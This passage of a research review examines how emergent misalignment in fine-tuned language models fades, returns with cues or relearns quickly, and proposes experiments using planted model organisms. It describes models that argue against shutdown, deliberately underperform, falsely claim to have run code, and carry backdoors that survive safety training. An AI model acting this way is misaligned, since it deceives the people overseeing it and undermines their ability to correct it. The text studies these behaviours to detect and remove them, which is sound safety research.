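In a second experiment, He and colleagues trained the model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a wrong hint in the prompt. They measured how often an answer that was correct without the hint switched to the wrong one when the hint was present. The rate was 26.1% in the original model, 70.3% after the training and 6.0% after supervised correction. The residual ratio is

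(6.0 − 26.1) / (70.3 − 26.1) = −0.45.

The correction went well past the starting point, so it must have taught the model something new about ignoring hints as well as undoing the cheating. Some of this was lost after 6,000 further examples of ordinary reasoning unrelated to hints, when the rate rose from 6.0% to 11.5%. Corrective training is itself recent and narrow, and later training can weaken it too.

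A low rate of bad behavior after corrective training can also mean that the training damaged the model. In one experiment, He and colleagues used *gradient ascent*, which trains a model to make the bad answers less likely, on a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat. The cheating rate fell to 0.3%, but the model then answered only 0.3% of the hinted questions correctly.

### Behaviour that returns with a cue

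The standard questions for emergent misalignment look like ordinary chat, and corrective data often do too. Dubiński and colleagues examined what misalignment remains in other settings. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when it was instructed to write each answer as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

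The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*, misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data. They obtained similar results with a different set of harmless data and with DeepSeek-V3.1. But the remaining rate of 0.41% is small, about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, with 100 answers to each in each of three training runs). Before correction, prompts that evoked coding had raised GPT-4o's rate from 20% to 65%, so the chat data removed most of the cued misalignment too, despite containing no code.

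Much more misalignment can remain when the corrective data differ more from the test setting. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned reward hacking in a realistic training process. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

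To explain these results, Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data both shifts the model's general behaviour and links bad behaviour to features of the training context, such as code templates. Later training on chat mainly reverses the general shift. The link to code survives because the chat data rarely train the model to behave differently with code.

Li and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account. For 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data generally drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If corrective training also has the most effect on prompts close to its training data, training on chat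 data would correct the model's behavior in chat first.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model has switched to an evil persona. When they used a prompt to give a model such a persona, its malice was unrelated to distance from the training data. This is good evidence against a wholesale switch, but it doesn't rule out a persona that the model has learned to adopt in some contexts more than others, which is how Su and colleagues' models behaved after training with a trigger phrase.

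Conditional misalignment therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the malicious disposition or unmasked it. The link between Python strings and malice probably came from the fine-tuning, since the original GPT-4o showed no sign of it. But the character that appears with the cue could still predate the fine-tuning. In that case, the new link would be unmasking an existing disposition, and the chat data would be masking it again wherever the cue is absent.

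These results also weaken the evidence from an influential control, in which models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching seemed free of broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with questions presented as material for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code gave almost none. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%. So in GPT-4.1, at least, a benign explanation for the insecure code had confined the misalignment to a setting that the earlier tests left out.

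Cues can be hard to guess from their meaning alone. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The resulting models seldom identified themselves as Hitler without that instruction. But an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back, presumably because it shared so many words with the original instruction.

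### How to test a correction

A corrective test should use good and bad answers to the same questions, with the same length and layout. If that is impractical, the experimenter can run the correction once with short good answers and once with long ones. A large difference in recovery would show that answer length accounts for part of the correction's effect.

Studies should also measure the size of the correction. Thirty-five steps at a high learning rate can change a model more than 100 at a low one, so the number of steps is a poor basis for comparing studies. Better measures are the total change in the weights and the change in the model's predictions on neutral text. A second copy of the misaligned model should then receive unrelated harmless training that produces a change of the same size. If that copy recovers just as well, the recovery did not depend on the content of the corrective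 data. Copies of the model saved during the bad training show how many examples it took for misalignment to appear, and that number should be compared with the number needed for recovery.

Tests after the correction should include prompts that resemble the bad data in subject, wording and format, and the original model should answer the same prompts. The tests also need many answers, because if the true rate of misaligned answers is 0.41%, a sample of 800 would contain none about 4% of the time.

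The most useful addition would be a control that uses a harmless habit. The experimenter trains a second copy of the original model to recommend a walk at the end of every piece of financial advice, for example, until the habit appears on other subjects about as often as the misalignment does. The experimenter then trains both models on the same good data, which contains no such recommendations. If the misalignment and the harmless habit fade at the same rate, the speed of recovery reflects how fine-tuning works and is not evidence that a persona was switched off.

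If the misalignment fades faster than the habit of recommending walks, a latent persona could explain the difference. Alternatively, the good data may be restoring a restraint that was still partly intact, because the original model had extensive training against harmful answers and none against recommending walks. Repeating the comparison in a model without safety training would help to separate these explanations. The experimenter should also train an untouched copy of the original model on the good data. If that copy becomes more cautious, as He and colleagues' results with hints suggest it might, the correction is adding new behaviour, and a return to the baseline rate would not mean that the corrected model had returned to its earlier state. A corrected model may also relearn the bad behaviour faster than an untouched one, even when the two give the same answers.

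## Whether the disposition returns faster on re-exposure

An experimenter can test whether a corrected model relearns the behaviour faster by adding a third phase: expose the model until the behaviour appears, correct it until the behaviour is back at its original rate, then expose it again. *Savings* measure how much less exposure the behaviour needs the second time:

savings = 1 − (second dose / first dose).

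If misalignment reaches a chosen rate after 100 training steps the first time and 20 the second, the savings (the fraction of steps saved on re-exposure) are 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. A value of 0 means the second exposure took as long as the first. A negative value means the corrected model took more steps to reach that rate than the original did, as the Qwen model in *An Emergent Mirage* seemed to do until the researchers matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

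In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn material he seemed to have forgotten in less time than he had first needed, an effect known as *savings*. Conditioning experiments show something similar. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone stops responding when the tone repeatedly comes without food, which psychologists call *extinction*. The response often returns after only a few new pairings of the tone with food.

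The simple models of dose and reversal predict that a disposition returns no faster on re-exposure. In Model 1, 100 bad examples raise the log-odds of a reckless answer from −6 to 0, 100 good examples bring them back to −6, and raising them to 0 again takes another 100 bad examples. A system with two stable states also switches at the same dose every time. A faster return therefore requires a trace that the behavioural test did not detect. A deleted prompt leaves no trace, so the re-exposure test is useful mainly for changes to weights or saved notes.

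### The three-stage experiments

Huang and colleagues added a third phase to their experiments with safe answers and misaligned advice. They stopped the reverse training when a model's score was back near its starting value, then trained the model again on the first kind of data. They also ran all three phases with positive or negative film reviews. To find the stopping point, they tested the model every 128 steps, then at every step in the stretch where the score came close to its starting value.

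The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the behaviour returned in the third phase. This held for all three kinds of behaviour and every model family tested. With emergent misalignment, a few steps of training on bad advice fully restored the behaviour. The paper presents these results as curves and does not calculate savings.

The researchers' explanation is that a score can return to its old value while the answers behind it stay different. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are misaligned both before the first exposure and after the correction. At first, those answers might be spread evenly over 100 kinds of bad advice, but after the correction, half of them might be of the kind in the training data. The model would then give that kind of answer 50 times as often as before, so training on the same bad data would push it towards misalignment more strongly.

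To look for this trace, Huang and colleagues measured the probability that copies of Gemma 2 2B assigned to the data from the first phase after their scores had returned to the original level. The table gives the average log-probability per token over three seeds. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Steps in the first phase | Safe answers | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | −1.38 | −2.33 |
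| 128 | −1.15 | −2.16 |
| 256 | −1.11 | −2.19 |
| 512 | −1.07 | −2.10 |
| 1,024 | −1.04 | −2.14 |

None of the corrected models returned to the original value. But some of the jump between the first two rows may come from the reverse training itself, which the original model did not have. Training on good advice could, for example, teach a model the general style of advice, which would make bad advice more probable too. The change from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence of a trace, because all of those models had reverse training. That change is clear for safe answers but weak for bad advice, which was less probable after 1,024 steps than after 128 with one seed.

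The first and third phases also used the same kind of data, so a model that had retained only the wording of the bad advice could relearn it faster, even if no broader disposition remained. An experimenter could check this by using bad medical advice in the first phase and risky financial advice in the third. Faster learning in the third phase would then be better evidence that the model had retained a general tendency toward recklessness.

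### Matching the starting point

A correction that stops slightly too early can look like savings. Suppose the original model gives misaligned answers 0.1% of the time and the corrected one 3%. In Model 1, the original needs about 115 bad examples to reach even odds of a misaligned answer, and the corrected model needs only 58. Savings would be 0.5, even though the only remaining trace is a small shift that the experimenter overlooked.

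Those two models would have counted as equal under Huang and colleagues' matching rule. The rule allowed a difference of 0.5 percentage points for safety and sentiment but 3 points for misalignment, because they measured misalignment on only 44 questions. With one answer to each question, a single misaligned answer changes the rate by 2.3 points. Measuring log-probability margins and using prompts that resemble the bad data would allow a closer match.

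Exact matching may be impossible, but *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows how to adjust for the remaining differences. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. A control version of the model was trained on both names equally often, but never together. Both versions were then trained on the same long series of other new facts, which made the first ones fade. Finally, Zhou taught the original facts to both versions and compared how quickly they learned each one.

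At the point of greatest forgetting, the version that had once learned a fact still favoured the right answer slightly more than the other version did, by about 0.4 in log-odds. Zhou therefore measured how far each version rose from its own starting level. For example, if the version that had once learned the fact rises from −1.5 to 1.0 and the other from −1.9 to 0.4, the gains are 2.5 and 2.3, and the difference of 0.2 is the advantage from earlier learning. The measured advantage averaged 0.177 and was positive with all three seeds.

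Subtracting the starting levels is not quite enough, because a model that starts higher may also rise faster. Zhou therefore plotted each fact's advantage against its difference in starting level, fitted a straight line, and read off the advantage at zero difference, which was still positive with every seed. A second method, which compared facts at similar starting levels, gave advantages of 0.22 to 0.26. Both adjustments become unreliable if few facts have similar starting levels in the two versions.

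Zhou had planned to require that the two versions' answers be nearly identical before relearning, with a measured distance of no more than 0.03. The distance never fell below about 0.042 in a working model. Models with the same history but different seeds later turned out to be 0.040 apart, so the limit was stricter than chance variation allows. An experimenter should measure the distance between seeds before choosing a tolerance. Models can also match because both are damaged. Zhou could bring the two versions closer by training them on wrong answers at a high learning rate, but afterwards they could hardly predict text.

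Even a perfect match in behaviour would not mean that the weights had returned to their original state. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to make them refuse less or answer more briefly, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. Where fine-tuning restored the original behaviour, it did so by changing the weights in other ways. On average, it reversed only 0.4% of the edit. An earlier change can stay in the weights while a later one offsets it, and weakening the later change might be enough to bring back the behaviour that the earlier one produced.

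### Finding where the trace is stored

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, located savings (faster relearning) within a network. They were interested in people adopted from abroad as children, who lose their first language but can later relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained speech-recognition models on one language, such as German, then switched them abruptly to another, such as French. Within 4,000 updates, the models' recognition of German had fallen to about the level of guessing without the audio. The models eventually recognised French as well as models trained only on French.

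When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on German, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had been trained on English and then French. The second comparison rules out a general benefit from having learned any earlier language.

To find the trace of the earlier German training, Plantinga and colleagues swapped blocks of four layers between models that had once learned German and models that had not. They briefly retrained the connections to fit the transplanted layers, then repeated the German training. The difference in learning speed was smallest after they swapped the four earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. According to the abstract, the advantage disappeared, but the detailed results support only a large reduction.

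The same method should be easier with a fine-tuned language model, because the experimenter has the original weights. After the correction, the experimenter could restore those weights in one block of layers at a time and re-expose each version. If restoring one block sharply reduced savings, the trace would depend on that block. Restoring a block could also undo part of the correction, so each version would need a new baseline test before re-exposure.

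How long a trace lasts may depend on what it consists of. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with known grammatical rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but could still interpret them in a prompt. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training, as random variation in the updates slowly altered their internal representations. Savings that depend on such representations should therefore be large after a short correction and shrink after a very long one. The speech models' trace was more durable, levelling off after about 15,000 updates in the new language, perhaps because so much of the later processing relied on the early layers.

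A trace can also be very small. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained toy networks to stop reporting one feature of their input. In networks whose early layer was frozen, resetting a single number restored much of the lost ability to detect the feature. Another change also raised the output, but the output was then higher when the feature was absent than when it was present, so a larger output alone did not show that the ability had returned. After re-exposure, an experimenter should likewise check that the original disposition has returned across different subjects, and that the model is not just giving more bad or incoherent answers of some other kind.

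### Persona directions after a weight edit

Nadaf used a related test to check whether a weight edit had removed a persona or only hidden it. He edited six weight matrices of the original Qwen model so that they could no longer write the reckless-speaker directions into its internal activity. He then steered the edited and unedited models along the main direction at increasing strengths. Each model's onset dose was the lowest strength that raised its log-probability margin at least 4 nats above its unsteered level.

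The onset dose was 0.15 in both models, and the margin rose about 21% more steeply with dose in the edited model. Steering the edited model in a random direction had almost no effect. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the part of the activity that the edit was meant to clear. He concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it.

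The 97% describes the model's activity. It does not mean that the edited weights grew back, because most layers were unedited and could still produce the same pattern. Steering adds the direction straight to the activity, bypassing the edited weights, and the edit did not change how later layers respond to that direction. This makes the unchanged onset dose less surprising. Nadaf measured only probabilities in this test and did not sample any answers.

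The result does not measure savings, because the model had neither learned the behaviour nor relearned it. An experimenter could learn more by fine-tuning the edited and unedited models on the same bad advice and counting the examples each needed to become misaligned. If the edited model needed far more examples than the unedited one, and a model with an equally large random edit did not, that would suggest that this learning normally uses the structure the edit disrupted.

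### Why savings do not date a disposition

Faster relearning, or savings, shows that the first exposure left a trace, but it can occur whether that exposure created a disposition or unmasked one. Zhou used invented facts, and Plantinga and colleagues trained their speech models from random weights, so in both cases training created what the models later relearned faster. The base models that Huang and colleagues trained on film reviews also changed faster the second time, although they must already have been able to write both kinds of review.

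To get evidence that a disposition is older than the exposure, experimenters have to compare how fast a model first acquires it with how fast the model acquires an equally complex but unfamiliar behaviour. This is an inference, as none of these studies applies the comparison to dispositions. A latent persona would be a trace of earlier learning, left by pre-training. The experimenter's first exposure would then be the model's second, and it should show savings, meaning faster learning because of the earlier exposure.

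The control proposed earlier for counting bits, the adviser who prefers the alphabetically second option and distrusts wood, could serve here too. Suppose an experiment gave these results, in training examples:

| Behaviour | First exposure | Second exposure | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless adviser | 100 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Unfamiliar adviser | 1,000 | 200 | 0.8 |

Savings on re-exposure are the same for both, so we can't use them to tell whether a disposition was created or unmasked. But the reckless adviser needed only 100 examples the first time, compared with 1,000 for the other, so pre-training could account for a saving of 1 − 100/1,000, or 0.9.

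Zhou's experiment used facts the model had never seen as a baseline. These took a median of just under four updates to learn, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18%. Plantinga and colleagues used never-exposed speech models as a similar baseline. Nobody can be sure that a model has never been exposed to something like a given persona, so persona experiments have to use the control behaviour instead of an unexposed model.

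Very large savings may count slightly against unmasking. If a persona is so accessible that ten examples bring it out, there is little room to reduce that number on a second exposure. A fall from ten examples to eight gives savings of only 0.2. A fall from 1,000 to 20 means that the first exposure made a large, lasting change to the model. It could have built a new character, or it could have attached an existing one to the role of assistant.

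### How to trace a full loop

A savings test compares how quickly the disposition appears on first exposure and on re-exposure. To measure hysteresis, the experimenter also needs to track the disposition as the dose is lowered in the same steps by which it was raised. For fine-tuning, a convenient dose is the share of bad answers in a continuing supply of training data, with good and bad answers matched in form, as in a corrective test.

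The experimenter starts with entirely good data and raises the bad share in equal steps to 100%, training at each level until the behaviour settles. The share then goes back down through the same levels, without resetting the model. The results might look like this:

| Share of bad data | Misaligned answers, rising | Misaligned answers, falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 25% | 2% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 70% |
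| 75% | 60% | 88% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

The experimenter can measure the gap between the paths as the difference in misalignment rates at a given dose or the difference in doses at a given rate. The misalignment rates differ by 60 percentage points at a 50% share and by an average of 22 points over the five levels. By straight-line interpolation, the model reaches 50% misalignment at a share of 70% on the way up and falls back to it at 40% on the way down, a gap of 30 points. The experimenter should also plot both paths in log-odds.

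Raising the share a second time lets the experimenter measure savings. If the model now reaches 50% misalignment at a share of 56% instead of 70%, savings are 1 − 56/70, or 0.2. In this example, 4% of answers were still misaligned when the share returned to zero, so the experimenter would first have to correct the remaining misalignment or adjust for it as Zhou did.

The experimenter should define "settled" in advance, for example as three tests in a row that differ by no more than chance would allow. With 500 independent answers and a true rate near 50%, chance can move a result by about four points in either direction. The learning rate should stay constant, because a rate that falls during training would make the model change more slowly on the way back and produce a gap by itself. In many training programs, the optimiser also keeps running averages of recent updates, so training at one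 level has some influence on the next. Zhou avoided this by starting each relearning run with a fresh optimiser, and an experimenter could do the same at each level of the loop.

Luo and colleagues' results show that a model can keep changing internally after its behaviour has settled. In their models, halving the learning rate doubled the time behaviour took to change but quadrupled the time before the underlying representations were lost. The experimenter should therefore repeat the whole loop with each level held two and four times as long, to check that the gap is not just due to slow adjustment. Longer runs also involve more training of every kind, so the experimenter should train a separate copy on good data alone for the same total number of steps.

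A final copy of the model should go through the same loop, trained on the unfamiliar adviser's answers instead of the bad advice. If its loop is just as wide, the hysteresis probably comes from fine-tuning in general. Its first rise is also the baseline for judging whether the reckless adviser had a head start.

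## Testing the signatures on models with a known history, and combining them

A head start over an equally complex but unfamiliar behaviour is the best sign so far that a disposition predates the exposure, but nobody knows how often this sign is wrong, or how often jumps, fast reversals and the other signatures are. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can perform identically before training. To learn how far to trust a signature, experimenters have to test it on models whose history is known, usually because researchers planted the behaviour.

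### Building the test cases

Researchers could test the signatures on *model organisms*, their term for models with planted behaviours. They would train two groups from the same starting model. One group would learn a hidden tendency that shows only after a cue. The other would get the same amount of training on the same prompts, but with ordinary answers. Both would then undergo an exposure that makes the behaviour appear without the cue, until the two groups show it equally often. The exposure would have unmasked the tendency in the first group and created it in the second, so a signature is useful only if its results differ between them.

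The planted tendency should be arbitrary. Every language model is trained on text about flatterers and reckless advisers, so a control group might already have a latent tendency towards either behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks such as a preference for Italian dishes and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Their main models are based on OLMo2-1B, whose training data are public, so researchers can search them for precedents.

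The groups should also be equally capable. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two models that both showed a planted behaviour 71% of the time, although one had deteriorated so badly that it repeated itself in ordinary chat. If only one group had such damage, a difference in how fast the behaviour faded might come from the damage rather than from the behaviour's origin. The hidden tendency must also still be present when the exposure begins. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sets the same requirement for hidden abilities, because a model that has lost an ability looks just like one that is concealing it. Presenting the cue to a spare copy of the model shows whether the tendency is still there.

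How researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. Szablewski and colleagues investigate a suspicion that behaviours added after the rest of training are unrealistically easy to detect from a model's internal activity. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did much worse on behaviours planted with unusually heavy or light training than on those planted in the standard way. An experimenter should therefore plant the behaviour at several strengths and by several methods, or the results will hold for only one kind of planting.

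### Hidden abilities and the size of the dose

The best-studied planted cases concern abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, even though the ability was just as certain to be present. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution, which is the reason for measuring the dose in bits.

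The dose also depended on how the model came to hide the ability. In a toy experiment, small networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks that learned the task first and were locked afterwards. If pre-training resembles the first kind of lock and safety training the second, two equally latent personas could need quite different doses.

Training on examples from one subject sometimes restored performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. Narrow training can therefore have a broad effect when the broad ability is known to predate it, as the persona account of emergent misalignment supposes. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers slightly raised performance on two of the four tasks. Those answers contained no better solutions, so the training must have disturbed the lock.

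Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did poorly in mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind built to resist elicitation. Prompting recovered the ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant kind. So if steering an untouched copy of a model does not bring out a disposition, that is only weak evidence that the disposition is missing.

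These results concern what a model can do, whereas a disposition is what it tends to do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform, also warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for their own reasons.

### Planted behaviours and persistence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and then to misbehave. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The tendency was in the weights before anyone typed the phrase, but someone who first saw the misbehaviour after typing it, and then saw it survive correction, would wrongly conclude from the simple proposal that the prompt had created the tendency.

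Persistence looks much less regular in later work. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with five versions of Meta's Llama models. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates at least mostly stopped the behaviour in four. But it returned when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only masked it. The outcome depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant the behaviour and how the researchers had generated the training answers. Tripling the learning rate also cut the number of steps needed for pirate training by a factor of more than ten.

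Other planted behaviours disappear after little further training. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used a model that followed instructions hidden in encoded text and denied doing so. After training on 500 examples of ordinary instruction data, the rate at which it followed them fell from 81.8% to about 8%. Training meant to make the model honest had a similar effect and also raised the rate of confessions from 0.6% to 58.5%, but most of those confessions came from a model that no longer followed the hidden instructions. A fine-tuning test can evidently erase the disposition it is meant to measure.

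Persistence depends partly on the stage of training at which a behaviour enters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) examined two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence, which made them less likely to act in their own interest in simulated dilemmas. One version was only fine-tuned on the philosophy, while the other was first trained on synthetic documents about it. During the same harmless training, the version that was only fine-tuned lost up to 88% of the effect and the other lost up to 39%. There was only one run of each, so the exact figures may not hold.

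Behaviour that comes back is no easier to interpret. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models trained to ignore misleading cues. After 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning, Google's Gemma seemed to lose 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the method. But the same fine-tuning made the original Gemma follow cues more often. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, the relapse was too small to distinguish from chance.

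Behaviours that predate the exposure thus range from ones that 500 harmless examples erase to ones that nobody managed to remove. In the same experiments, planting created the link between cue and behaviour, so newly created links evidently cover the same range. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that later fine-tuning could erase a planted behaviour in an agent, leave some or all of it, or reroute it. Until someone measures a difference between old and new dispositions under matched conditions, persistence deserves almost no weight.

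### First acquisition in planted dispositions

The evidence for a head start is better. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, gave five copies of Qwen3-8B one hidden tendency each, such as ignoring obvious dangers or arguing against being shut down. Each tendency appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Five control models behaved well under every prompt. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt failed to distinguish the models with hidden tendencies from the controls.

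The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on 450 open examples of the behaviour, but allowed only a randomly chosen share of the parameters to change. When 5% were trainable, every planted model showed more of its behaviour than its control did. No model learned anything when too few were trainable, and the controls caught up when all of them were. An experimenter who uses ordinary fine-tuning could therefore miss a head start.

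They also trained each planted model on all five behaviours. Four of the models learned their own behaviour almost as fully with 5% of the parameters as with all of them, but this was not true for the other behaviours. The fifth model, which had a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even that behaviour. So the method missed one of the five planted dispositions in this version of the test.

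The controls may have learned slowly because they had been trained to behave well under the same prompts that brought out the bad behaviour in the planted models. A further experiment largely avoids this problem by comparing seven planted models from another group's collection with the unmodified Qwen3-14B. The planted models still learned faster, most clearly when 10–20% of an adapter's parameters were trainable, even though the training examples were only related to their hidden behaviours. For instance, a model with a hidden scepticism about AI legislation was trained on answers that dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

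The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. An automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trainable, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for the false claims and 0% for the other two. Safety training presumably discourages anger and drug advice more strongly than it does false claims about code, which may partly explain the gap.

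For a suspected case of emergent misalignment, the experimenter would run this test on the model copy saved before the exposure, with several unfamiliar behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a real disposition.

### Misaligned models and toxic characters

If fine-tuning only selects a villain that the model could already play, the misaligned model should resemble the original model playing a villain. Costa and Vicente tested this with their moral questionnaire, which covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B to answer as eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a cult lieutenant. In these roles, the models gave low scores to care and fairness. The versions fine-tuned on insecure code, answering with no assigned character,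 kept care and fairness high and raised their scores for other concerns, a pattern that none of the eight characters reproduced.

This counts only moderately against the simplest version of elicitation. Eight characters are a small sample of what a model can play, and all eight openly admire cruelty or domination. A malicious character that lies about its values would also claim to care about fairness, as would a character that agrees with every statement put to it. GPT-4o passed a check that required looking up numbers in a table, which rules out a failure to follow instructions but not a habit of agreeing.

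Internal measurements are harder to explain by a change of character alone. Costa and Vicente recorded the activity of Qwen3-235B as it prepared to play 1,000 personas, and calculated how many directions that activity effectively varied along. At the last layer, the number was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. Training on secure code produced a drop about a third as large. Shifting every persona equally far in the same darker direction would not change the number. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only half a percentage point, and each was trained just once.

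This breakdown could happen alongside the selection of a darker character, and the steering of persona features is still good evidence for that selection. But Costa and Vicente suggest that the "toxic persona" feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* might reflect a failure to keep characters apart. They propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers in each role. If the assistant still turned malicious, that would show that selection can happen without a breakdown.

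An experimenter could also plant a case by fine-tuning a model to answer everyday questions as the gossip columnist, then giving it the questionnaire without assigning it a role. If this model also scored high on care and fairness, the mismatch would be a side effect of fine-tuning and not evidence against selection.

### Combining signatures with likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* states how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

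likelihood ratio = probability of the result if unmasked / probability of the result if created.

A ratio of 1 means the result is irrelevant. To combine results, the experimenter starts with the odds that the exposure unmasked the disposition and multiplies them by each ratio. The ratios used here are illustrative, since no study has measured them.

Suppose a jump at a small dose has a ratio of 1.5, fast reversal 1.3 and fast first acquisition 3. Savings on re-exposure get a ratio of 1, because created and unmasked dispositions both relearn faster. From even odds,

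1 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 3 = 5.85,

which is a probability of 5.85/6.85, or 85%, that the exposure unmasked the disposition.

That multiplication is valid only if the results are independent of one another within each group. A high learning rate or a narrow dataset can produce a shallow change that both appears suddenly and reverses quickly. Imagine 100 planted cases of each kind:

| Result | Unmasked | Created | Ratio |
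|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Fast reversal | 65 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Both | 54 | 36 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the first two ratios gives 1.95, but the ratio for cases with both results is only 1.5, because in both groups 90% of the behaviours that jumped also reversed quickly. Once the experimenter has seen the jump, the fast reversal adds no evidence. Including the ratio of 3 for fast first acquisition gives combined odds of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, and a probability of 82%. If the experimenter already knows that the update was shallow, the jump may be uninformative as well. In that case only fast first acquisition counts, giving odds of 3 and a probability of 75%.

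First acquisition also overlaps with the jump if both come from the same dose-response curve. Its full ratio is justified only if the experimenter compares it with an unfamiliar behaviour trained in the same way, because a shallow update would speed up both.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratios. Someone who began with a 20% probability of unmasking would end at 59% after applying all three ratios, and at 43% after applying only the one for first acquisition.

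Measuring the ratios will take many planted models. If 15 of 20 models with a hidden tendency learned it quickly, and 5 of 20 models without it did too, the ratio would be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 6.7. Starting from even odds, the probability of unmasking could then be anywhere from 57% to 87%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had ten planted models and declined to estimate detection rates from them. Ratios from planted models may also overstate how well the signatures work on real cases, since Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that planted misalignment can be very easy to detect or remove.

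### A protocol

1. Write down the behaviour, the tests, the starting odds and the probabilities that will count as a verdict. Decide which results are likely to share a cause.
2. Save the original weights and everything else the exposure could change. Test the original on ordinary prompts and on prompts that resemble the exposure.
3. Build planted models at several strengths, with matched controls. Give all of them code names, so that whoever scores the later steps does not know which is which.
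4. On copies of the original, measure how quickly the model first acquires the behaviour and several unfamiliar ones of similar complexity. Vary the share of trainable parameters.
5. Run the exposure at widely spaced doses, then at closely spaced ones with new seeds. Give other copies harmless training of the same form and amount.
6. Withdraw the exposure from one store at a time, then from all of them.
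7. Correct the behaviour with good answers matched in length and format. Correct a harmless habit in the same way for comparison.
8. Match the corrected model to the original on a sensitive measure, then expose both. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) uses two kinds of further training at this stage, one on the original bad data and one on unrelated reasoning problems.
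9. Look in the original weights for structure that could produce the behaviour. Repeat the exposure with that structure blocked, and with random directions blocked.
10. Put the planted models and their controls through steps 4 to 9. Calculate the likelihood ratios from their results, including ratios for combinations of results, and only then apply them to the suspected case.

Steps 2, 4 and 9 are the ones to keep on a small budget, because they examine the model as it was before the exposure.

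### Confounds and their controls

| Confound | Signature it distorts | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
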